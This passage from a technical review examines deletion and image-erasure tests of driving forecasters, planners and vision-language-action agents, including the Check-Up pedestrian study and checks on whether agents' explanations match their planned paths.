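| Road users deleted | Purpose | Abs(Δ), average of six models |
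|---|---|---|
| All non-causal ones | Main test, since a person's driving should not change | 0.131 m |
| A random set of non-causal ones, as many as there are causal ones | Control for the number deleted | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | Comparison that needs no labels | 0.089 m |
| All causal ones | Check that the models respond to road users who matter | 0.145 m |

In the main test, Abs(Δ) ranged from 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the model's original error. The error barely changed in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes as much as eight. In one scene, several predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road after the deletion. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models had been using other vehicles to locate the road, even though the models also received a map.

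Deleting causal road users had nearly three times the effect of deleting the same number of non-causal ones, so the models do distinguish between the two groups to some extent. Distance may explain part of the difference, because causal road users tend to be closer, and the models generally responded more to deletions of nearby road users. A better control would match the two groups for distance as well as number.

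Deletion often reduced the prediction error. For MultiPath++, deleting the non-causal road users reduced it in 43.0% of scenes, and deleting the causal ones reduced it in 42.7%. The second result is surprising because the driver was reacting to the causal road users. However, both counts include tiny changes, and random changes would reduce the error about half the time, so the percentages alone do not show that the deleted road users had been misleading the model.

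More training data made the predictions steadier. With 10% of the data, Abs(Δ) was 37% of the model's original error, compared with 25% with all of it. Random deletion during training had a smaller effect:

| Deleted at random in training | Original error | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| 10% of surrounding road users | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
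| 10% of stationary surrounding road users | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |

Deleting only stationary road users during training made the model more accurate, but no steadier relative to its error than the model trained with deletions of any kind. In an experiment with another model, deleting labelled non-causal road users during training reduced the share only from 38% to 37%.

### Forecasts, drivers and chains of influence

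These models are trained to match recorded paths, which resembles behaviour cloning, but they only forecast a path and do not drive. The benchmark does not test what would happen if a car followed the altered prediction. Its metric, minADE, scores only the closest of six predicted paths, so it also misses some changes that would matter on the road. For example, if a model's most probable path changes from driving on to braking, minADE stays the same as long as both paths are among the six before and after the deletion.

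The recorded driver was not always a person. Waymo describes its open data as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving, and *PAVE* (2025), which introduces another driving dataset, notes that the motion recordings do not identify which segments are which. The recorded path may therefore come from Waymo's software, even though the labels describe what would influence a human driver. If that software slowed down for parked cars that people would ignore, a model could correctly learn to do the same and still fail the test.

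The instructions also excluded indirect influence. In a queue of five cars, labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead, even though braking by the first car could eventually slow the whole queue. A driver who sees brake lights at the front of the queue may ease off early. The benchmark would penalize a model for doing the same, because the front car counts as "non-causal".

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, studied such chains in a simulator where people on foot avoid each other according to fixed rules. They could rerun a scene without one neighbour and measure the true effect E_i, which is the average distance between the person's paths with and without neighbour i. They then compared it with Ê_i, the change in a model's prediction after the same deletion:

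error = (1/K) Σ |Ê_i − E_i|

Across six models, the average error was 0.02 to 0.05 for neighbours with no effect, 0.33 to 0.72 for those with a direct effect, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those who affected the person only through someone else. The best model tended to underestimate true effects, especially indirect ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that models respond too little to indirect causes, rather than too much to irrelevant neighbours. Their evidence is stronger for the underestimates, because a model that ignored everyone would have no error for irrelevant neighbours.

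In their simulator, removing more than two neighbours together often changed the simulated person's path, even though each of those neighbours had no effect alone. This can happen whenever cues are redundant. The main deletion in the Waymo benchmark removes about 87% of road users, which would leave about five in a scene of 40. A person might drive faster on such an empty street, so some of the models' responses may have been reasonable. The control with fewer deletions reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

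### Newer models and repeated training

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) applied the same labels to two newer forecasting models, MTR and EDA. Deleting causal road users changed their error by 61.7% and 72.7% respectively, while deleting non-causal ones changed it by 12.7% and 17.0%. The two kinds of deletion had similar effects on the 2022 models. The comparison is rough, because Jost and colleagues trained their models on only a fifth of the data, but it suggests that newer designs respond more selectively.

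They also measured how much each road user helped or harmed a prediction, using Shapley values:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of road users that excludes i, n is the total number of road users, and v is the prediction error when the model receives only the given set. The formula averages the effect of adding road user i over all possible orders of adding the road users. Suppose that either of two pedestrians alone reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.2 metres, and adding the other changes nothing. Each gets a value of −0.4, whereas deleting one at a time would give both a value of zero.

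Many road users in the input made QEANet, a model that predicts vehicle paths in nuScenes, less accurate. Its error was 1.05 metres with all road users, 1.12 with none, and 0.96 with only those that improved the prediction. But the researchers used the recorded path to identify these road users, so selecting them would reduce the error even if some had helped only by chance. In MTR, the same selection reduced the error only from 0.700 to 0.695 metres.

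Retraining changed which road users helped the model predict the path. Across five QEANet models that differed only in their random seeds, the helpful road users matched hardly more than chance would predict, while repeated runs of a single trained model gave closely matching results. A detailed list of the road users one network relies on may therefore not apply to another network with the same design. In MTR, road users with a causal label were only slightly more likely than chance to help. This does not contradict MTR's large response to causal deletions, because a road user can strongly affect a prediction while making it less accurate.

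### Attention and removal in PlanT 2.0

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) introduced a planner for the CARLA driving simulator. The planner receives objects as a list, so researchers can easily move, add or delete them. Unlike the forecasting models, it controls a simulated car. It learned by imitating PDM-lite, a rule-based driving program, so its responses are not evidence about models that imitate human drivers.

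PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, and its attention weights show how strongly information from each object feeds into the plan. Researchers often take high weights as a sign that an object matters. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared the weights with the effect of deleting each object in turn, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They defined an object's relevance as

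R_o = max(Δv_o / 2.0 m/s, ADE_o / 1.5 m)

Δv_o is the change in planned speed after deleting object o, and ADE_o is the average distance between the paths planned with and without it. An object is relevant if R_o is greater than 1. If deleting a car changes the planned speed by 3 metres per second and moves the path by an average of 0.3 metres, R_o is 1.5.

The thresholds of 2.0 and 1.5 allow for a fault in the planner, whose plan changes slightly when the same objects are listed in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set each threshold so that only about 1% of these changes exceeded it. This keeps list order, a nuisance cue that human drivers never encounter, from creating false positives, but it also makes the test miss real responses. For example, an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second (5.4 km/h) counts as irrelevant. Averaging the plans over several random orders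 might allow a lower threshold.

To classify each object as relevant or not, the researchers ranked the objects by attention and found the first drop in score by more than a factor of β. Every object above the drop counted as relevant. With scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, a β of 1.1 selects only the first object, while a β of 2 selects the first two. The table gives results for attention summed over all layers, using the β that worked best for each measure.

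| Road | Relevant objects found, one in the scene | Relevant objects found, two in the scene | Selected objects that were relevant, when one was selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

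On straight roads, nearly three quarters of the objects selected by attention had no effect above the threshold when deleted. At one junction, attention was highest for a car ahead that was already leaving, and missed the vehicle crossing the planner's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner learned to attend to the object ahead because PDM-lite sets its speed by that object.

The figures for two relevant objects may partly reflect the selection rule, since a rule that stops after one object can find at most half of them. Even so, the many false positives make attention poor evidence of what the planner uses. Attention is more useful for choosing which objects to delete first.

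Deletion tests need no human labels because an object counts as relevant if removing it changes the planner's response. The tests can therefore show which objects the planner uses, but not which ones it should use. For this planner, researchers could find out which objects should matter by running PDM-lite on the same edited scenes.

### Auditing a planner with physical rules

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for road users that influence a car's plan even though they could not physically affect the car. They tested SparseDrive, a planner trained by imitation on nuScenes, which converts camera images into an internal list of detected road users. They blanked one entry in the list at a time and recalculated the plan, leaving the images unchanged.

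They gave each road user a physical relevance score:

ρ_i = c_i · max(π_i, τ_i) · ω_i

Here c_i is the detector's confidence, and π_i measures how far the road user, or its predicted movement, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The value of τ_i rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer in time, and ω_i is a weight for the type of road user, which is higher for pedestrians, for example. For a single frame, the audit score is

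PCR_i = I_i (1 − ρ_i)

I_i is the change in the plan after blanking road user i, divided by the largest such change in the frame. The audit flags road users that score above 0.5, except those with ρ_i of at least 0.6. For example, it flags a parked car far from the road with I = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, which scores 0.81, but exempts a car directly ahead with I = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8.

Guo and colleagues first tried the audit on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner programmed to brake for roadside mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The audit found 89% of these shortcuts, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging every influential object found 92%, but only 34% of those flags were correct. The test shows that the score works when the physical rules are right, but it can't show that those rules match human driving, because the artificial planner's legitimate reactions followed similar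 rules.

On 81 real frames, blanking a physically relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed it by 4.8% on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies on an irrelevant road user as much as on a relevant one. But they compare the largest of many effects in each frame with an average effect, which exaggerates the similarity. It would be fairer to compare it with the effect of the most influential relevant road user in each frame. The scaling also gives the most influential road user I = 1 even if the plan barely moves, so a flagged road user may have little effect.

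They then blanked all the flagged road users together and let the planner plan again.

| Road users blanked | Average distance from the human path | Plans with a collision | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 m | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| Those flagged by the audit (1.63 per frame) | 0.96 m | 0.08% | 0.896 |
| Those flagged by influence alone (2.26 per frame) | 0.99 m | 0.16% | 0.881 |

Guo and colleagues delete all physically irrelevant road users and give a higher stability score the less the plan moves. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the audit has already blanked some of the road users that this test deletes. They note that in their artificial scenes, blanking everything irrelevant in advance gives a perfect score of 1. They therefore also inserted a new irrelevant object and repeated the whole procedure. Stability rose from 0.82 to 0.97 in this better test, which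 they ran only on artificial scenes.

They interpret the small changes in distance as a sign that this measure cannot detect reliance on irrelevant road users. That fits VAD's small error with blank cameras, but SparseDrive's plans also moved slightly further from the human path. The blank entries may have disturbed the planner, or some of the flagged road users may have been useful. The test used only 81 frames and no closed-loop driving, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

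### Human labels and physical rules

The Waymo labels and the physical rules can disagree about the same road user. The table applies their written definitions to five invented cases.

| Road user | Human labels | Physical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Car directly ahead, slowing down | Causal | Relevant |
| First car in a queue of five | Non-causal, by instruction | Relevant if it is in the car's corridor |
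| Pedestrian standing at the kerb, about to cross | Causal | Irrelevant while standing outside the corridor |
| Car in the next lane, braking for something hidden | Depends on the labeller | Irrelevant if it stays in its lane |
| Car in the corridor, detected with 30% confidence | Causal if the labeller sees it | Uncertain, and the audit may flag it |

The pedestrian and the car in the next lane show the main weakness of the physical rules. People respond to objects on a collision course, but also to what others may do next and to signs of hidden danger in how others behave. A planner that slowed down in either case would be driving as a careful person might, yet the audit could flag its response as a shortcut.

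The last row shows a fault in the formula. Detection confidence limits ρ, so with a weight of 1 the half-seen car's ρ is at most 0.3. If that car is also the most influential road user in the frame, its audit score is at least 0.7, and the procedure would blank a car in the planner's path. Removing confidence from the formula would correct this, but the audit would still miss any road user the detector did not pick up.

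Physical rules are easy to apply, consistent and independent of correlations in the training data. Human labels are a more direct measure of what influences a driver, but they are still opinions. The safest nuisance edits delete a single road user that received no votes and that the physical rules also classify as irrelevant. For causal edits, researchers could delete road users with all five votes and a high physical score. Where the two standards disagree, as with the pedestrian at the kerb, researchers need to test people in a driving simulator.

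## Erasing objects from the driver's camera images

Many driving agents work directly from camera images, which contain no list of road users to delete from, so researchers have to edit the images to test these agents. The first such tests moved or covered parts of the image, and later ones erased whole road users and filled in the background behind them.

### Early tests on cloned networks

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, tested PilotNet, which NVIDIA had trained to reproduce human steering from single images of the road ahead. They used the network's internal activity to find the regions that seemed to matter most, such as lane markings, road edges and other cars, and widened these regions by 30 pixels. They then shifted only these regions sideways, only the background, or the whole image. Over 200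 images, shifting the selected regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This edit suits a steering network because a driver who sees the lane shift to the left will predictably steer left. But all the highlighted regions moved together, so the test can't show whether PilotNet was responding to the lane markings, the parked cars or the bushes beside the road.

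Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network on human steering with an attention layer that weights parts of the image. They grouped the heavily weighted areas into patches, blacked out one patch at a time, and kept only the patches whose removal made the steering predictions worse. They discarded 62% of the patches on one set of recordings and 58% on another. Attention therefore highlighted much more than the network needed, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez later found for PlanT 2.0. However, this test would also discard a patch that misled the network, because covering it would not make the predictions worse.

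Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network on recordings of human driving to predict only whether the driver would go or stop, where "stop" included swerving. For each clip in which the driver had stopped, they removed one road user at a time from the images and picked as the cause the one whose removal gave the highest score for "go". Their pick matched the cause that people had labelled in 93% of test frames with congestion, 49% with a crossing vehicle, 47% with a parked vehicle and 36% with a crossing pedestrian. The method always picks a road user, even if no removal would have made the network predict "go".

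Li and colleagues also warn that removing the labelled cause may not change what a driver does. For example, a driver stopped behind another car at a red light will still wait if the car in front disappears.

### The Check-Up: two edits and six driving agents

Yang and colleagues allow for this problem in their test, the Check-Up. They judge whether the car needs to react to the pedestrian by looking at what the agent plans to do in the scene without the pedestrian. If a red light were holding the car back, the agent would plan to stop short anyway, and the scene would not count.

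They tested six released agents. LTF and DiffusionDrive receive the front camera image and ego status, and DiffusionDriveV2 also receives a laser scan. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 build on models that process both images and text. Some of the six are not pure imitation agents. The published methods for DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA include reinforcement learning, as does the training of Alpamayo 1.5. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator.

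Each agent planned a path from the original frame, from a copy with the pedestrian inpainted out, and from a copy with a night-style look. The night-style edit is a formula that darkens the picture, weakens its colours, and adds a blue tint and random noise. It takes a mid-grey pixel from 50% brightness to about 10%, before the tint. Yang and colleagues then calculate two displacements:

F = D(X_O, X_R)

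I = D(X_O, X_N)

D is the mean displacement over 2.5 seconds. X_O is the path planned from the original frame, X_R is the path planned from the frame with the pedestrian removed, and X_N is the path planned from the night-style picture. The average of F divided by the average of I is above 1 if removing the pedestrian changes an agent's plans more than changing the lighting does.

F has no direction, so Yang and colleagues add a score called hazard sensitivity:

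HS = ¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

Each Δ is a value with the pedestrian visible minus the same value with the pedestrian erased. All four values depend on the clearance, which is the distance between the car and the pedestrian's recorded position, minus 1.4 metres to account for their sizes. Tanh limits the last term to between −1 and 1, so the whole score also runs from −1 to 1.

In an invented scene, a car travels at 4 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 8 metres ahead. The agent plans to brake evenly and stop after 5 metres when the pedestrian is visible, but to continue at the same speed when the pedestrian is erased.

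| Value | Pedestrian erased | Pedestrian visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 if the plan avoids a collision, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T: share of the 2.5 seconds before clearance falls below 1 m | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| S: average clearance | 2.06 m | 3.30 m | 1.24 m |

Hazard sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.85) / 4, or about 0.81. F is 1.7 metres, so if the night-style edit moved the same plan by 0.5 metres, the ratio of F to I would be 3.4.

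Specificity, the steadiness score given earlier, applies to scenes where the pedestrian requires no reaction. If erasing someone on the pavement moves the path by 0.1 metres, specificity is exp(−0.1 / 0.5), or 0.82.

### Were the edits clean?

A separate detection network found the pedestrian in 100% of the original pictures and 89.9% of the night-style ones, but in only 8.5% of those edited to remove the pedestrian. The failed removals make the pedestrian look less important than it was. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits that passed the detector's check, the ratio of F to I rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.30–0.64, still below 1 for every agent.

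The researchers measured the effect of inpainting itself by pasting inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches shifted the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so most of F comes from removing the pedestrian rather than from the inpainting.

### How the plans responded

The first set of results comes from 246 scenes in Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so a plan to stay still was usually correct. To create more cases that required a reaction, Yang and colleagues repeated every scene with the agents' speed reading set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. Each combination of agent, scene and speed counted as one case, and 787 of the 4,428 cases required a reaction. The agents avoided the pedestrian in 15 of those 787 cases, or 1.9%.

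That figure depends on the half-metre thresholds for avoidance, but a looser rule would not have changed the overall result. In the 787 cases, the median gain in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every agent.

When the pedestrian's presence changed the plan, the new plan often passed closer to the pedestrian. Of 121 such cases, clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42. DiffusionDrive rarely reacted, but when it did, it usually moved away. SimLingo moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times.

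The other scores come from a different dataset, with 88 frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore. The last column gives the share of plans that hit the pedestrian when the speed reading was 8 metres per second.

| Agent | Planned distance relative to the human driver's | Hazard sensitivity | Specificity | F / I | Collisions, pedestrian visible / erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
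| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
| Recorded human path | 1.00 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Whether the pedestrian was visible in the camera images barely affected how often the plans hit the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive had few collisions mainly because its plans covered only half the distance that the human driver drove. A developer who compared only collision rates might conclude that it was good at yielding.

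Standard open-loop scores would not reveal the problem either. Erasing the pedestrian changed the agents' average distance from the human path by at most 7 centimetres. The change was similarly small when Li, Yu and colleagues blanked VAD's cameras.

### Is relighting a fair comparison?

A ratio below 1 may partly reflect the size of the edit, because the night-style edit changes every pixel while removing a pedestrian changes only one patch. Inpainting patches of empty road is a better control for size. Removing a pedestrian moves the plans at least six times as far as inpainting empty road does, so the agents do react to pedestrians, but they don't reliably avoid them.

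Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, but they did not test people with the darkened pictures. Drivers may reasonably slow down when they can see less, so not every response to the edit is a fault. It is hard to see why a person would speed up because a street was darker, but in the dark pictures DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster, and their plans passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 planned to go 8% slower and kept more distance.

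The formula does not add the headlights, reflections and lit windows of a real night. The result shows that the agents are sensitive to brightness, colour and noise, but not how they would drive after sunset.

### The human yardstick

Yang and colleagues computed the human score of 0.57 by comparing the human driver's recorded path with the agent's plan after the pedestrian was erased. They used the recorded path in place of the plan the agent made when the pedestrian was visible, so the score does not come from people who saw the edited images. They call it a reference rather than a ceiling because the two paths differ for reasons other than the pedestrian.

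The altered speed readings could make this difference larger. If the recorded driver was waiting at a light, the human path stays in place, while an agent given a speed reading of 8 metres per second plans to drive on. The human path then looks much safer, although the driver may not have been responding to the pedestrian.

Even so, the agents' low scores do not depend on the human figure. Gentle braking earned 0.81 in the invented scene, while no agent averaged more than 0.10.

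### Other limits of the Check-Up

Altering the speeds also makes the speed reading disagree with the camera images. VAD followed the speed reading when the two disagreed, and these agents might do the same. At the recorded speeds, where the two agree, the agents avoided the pedestrian in one of the 53 cases that required a reaction. That is again 1.9%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 10%.

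The test is open loop, so it judges each agent by a single plan. In traffic, an agent replans repeatedly, and one that at first planned to drive through a pedestrian might brake half a second later. It would have little time to do this in the frames from Boston and Singapore, where the pedestrians on or near the car's path were 5 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres per second, a car covers 12 metres in 1.5 seconds.

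SimLingo's results are the hardest to interpret because it was trained on simulated images but tested on real ones. It tended to move towards pedestrians, which may be because it failed to recognise them. The main finding stays the same if SimLingo is excluded, or if the agents whose methods include reinforcement learning are. LTF and DiffusionDrive scored 0.03 and 0.06 for hazard sensitivity, while an agent tuned by reinforcement learning had the highest score, 0.10.

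Four of the seven advance predictions that Yang and colleagues made for Singapore held:

- The lighting edit moved every agent's plans more than removing the pedestrian did.
- The agents kept nearly the same order for planned distance (rank correlation 0.90).
- They kept roughly the same order for specificity (rank correlation 0.60).
- SimLingo had the most collisions, and its rate changed by less than 3 percentage points when the pedestrian disappeared.

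The result for specificity is weak. It only just reached the required correlation of 0.60, and because the test covered five agents, a random order would do as well about one time in six. (NVIDIA had replaced the sixth agent with a newer version after the predictions were fixed.)

One failed prediction was that hazard sensitivity would stay clearly below 0.15 for every agent. The estimates for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were 0.09 and 0.11, but their 95% intervals extended to 0.18 and 0.20. Another was that more than 70% of the exact scores from other cities would fall inside the Boston intervals, but only 60% did. The third concerned the angle between the changes the two edits caused, a measure the researchers have since dropped.

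### Erasing every object in turn

The Check-Up removes one chosen pedestrian from each frame. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, instead removed every object a detector found, one at a time. They took 210 crowded frames from nuScenes, each with 6 to 32 detected objects, and used an image generator to fill in the background. They gave the resulting 3,062 edited images to Alpamayo 1.

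Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, so the researchers averaged several paths for each image. They then measured the mean distance between the average path for the original image and the average path for the edited one. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Object erased | Number | Average shift of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m |
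| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m |

The order looks partly like a human driver's. Traffic lights matter more than cars, although they take up far less of the picture. Among the 119 lights whose colour software could identify, erasing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres on average and erasing a green one by 0.23 metres. A person would also respond more to losing a red light, because it is a reason to stay stopped. But the measure gives only the size of the shift, not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the agent planned to set off.

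Size may explain why buses and trucks rank so high. The most influential object in each frame covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the next most influential. Erasing a bus replaces a large part of the picture, and Panda and colleagues did not erase equally large patches of empty road for comparison.

Some rankings within single frames look clearly unlike a person's. In one frame, a tennis racket had the greatest effect of any object. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a ball-shaped roadside fixture ranked above a person crossing. Panda and colleagues think such cases may be typical.

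The rankings are too unstable to support that view. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank across the seeds, and 39.7% of the top three stayed in the top three. If the rankings were random, with about 15 objects per frame, a top-three object would stay in the top three in two further runs about 4% of the time, so the rankings contain some information. But any single surprising result, such as the tennis racket, could easily be due to random sampling. Comparing two runs on the same unedited picture would show how large a shift chance alone produces.

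Panda and colleagues also report that removing an object brought the best predicted path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but small random shifts would give about the same percentage, as with the deletions in the Waymo benchmark.

The inputs were also unusual because the researchers blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image instead of a sequence. A still image gives few clues about which way a pedestrian is walking, so a person looking at it might also confuse someone who had finished crossing with someone about to start.

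Redundant cues can hide an object's importance here too. Panda and colleagues describe a scene with a person on the crossing and two red lights, where any one of the three is enough to stop the car.

### Erasing the object that an explanation names

Some driving agents write an explanation before planning a path, and it often names an object. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, erased that object from the camera images and let the agent write a new explanation and plan a new path. If the agent first wrote "I'm moving right because a truck is blocking the lane", both the explanation and the path should change once the truck is erased.

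They tested AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of real driving events. For each agent, they found the named object in every camera and every frame, corrected the outlines by hand and erased it. They chose the erasing software after five people rated three programs on a five-point scale. The chosen program scored 4.61, compared with 3.65 and 3.40, largely because it also removed shadows and reflections. They then discarded edits that still revealed the object, for instance by leaving the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 named objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

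The new explanations never treated the erased object as still present, so what the agents wrote about these objects depended at least partly on the images. The paths responded less consistently. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

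Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by hand but do not report how often the new path contradicted the new explanation. Their results therefore show only that the two can contradict each other when an object is erased.

They do give numbers for the unedited scenes. They selected scenes in which an agent said it would move left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

| Agent | Recordings | Paths ending on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
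|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo agents' statements matched their paths about as often as a coin toss would. However, the measure may be unfair to them, because their explanations often describe a small movement within the lane, such as edging left around a barrier. On a road that bends right, a car that edges left will still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's paths are so far apart that many are probably turns, where the stated side and the final side are bound to agree. Measuring each path's position relative to the centre of the lane would show whether the comparison is unfair.

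Comparing the two Alpamayo agents does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1 as trained only on examples and otherwise identical to Alpamayo 1.5, but NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists other new features in Alpamayo 1.5, including navigation instructions and a flexible number of cameras. The mismatch between words and paths appears in both agents.

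### Comparing the results for the same agents

The three 2026 studies share some of the same models, in one case under different names. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, lists the model's version as Alpamayo 1, so Panda and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues tested the same agent. Manalu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both included Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA.

The two studies may have found responses of similar size to erasing pedestrians, although the reported shifts differ. Erasing a person moved Alpamayo 1's path by 0.46 metres on average, while Alpamayo 1.5's specificity of 0.84 corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 metres when the pedestrian required no reaction. Yang and colleagues measured only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, but the Alpamayo agents plan 6.4 seconds ahead. If two plans differ by a constant acceleration, the average gap between them grows with the square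 of the time, so a gap of 0.09 metres over 2.5 seconds would be about 6.6 times as large over 6.4 seconds, or about 0.6 metres. The studies also differed in cameras, frames and the version of the agent.

PilotNet's strong response to shifted lane markings is also consistent with the weak responses to pedestrians. A cloned network needs the lane's position in every frame to match human steering. Pedestrians who force the driver to brake probably appear in far fewer frames, so an agent can match nearly all of the recorded driving without learning to yield.

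The results for explanations and pedestrians are more worrying when taken together. AutoVLA stopped mentioning objects once they had disappeared, and its paths usually went to the side it had stated, so a passenger who read its explanations might reasonably expect it to yield to the people it mentioned. Yet seeing a pedestrian in its way improved its hazard sensitivity by only 0.02. The two studies used different recordings, so a direct test would erase the pedestrian from frames in which AutoVLA names one as its reason for slowing down, and measure whether the planned speed rises.
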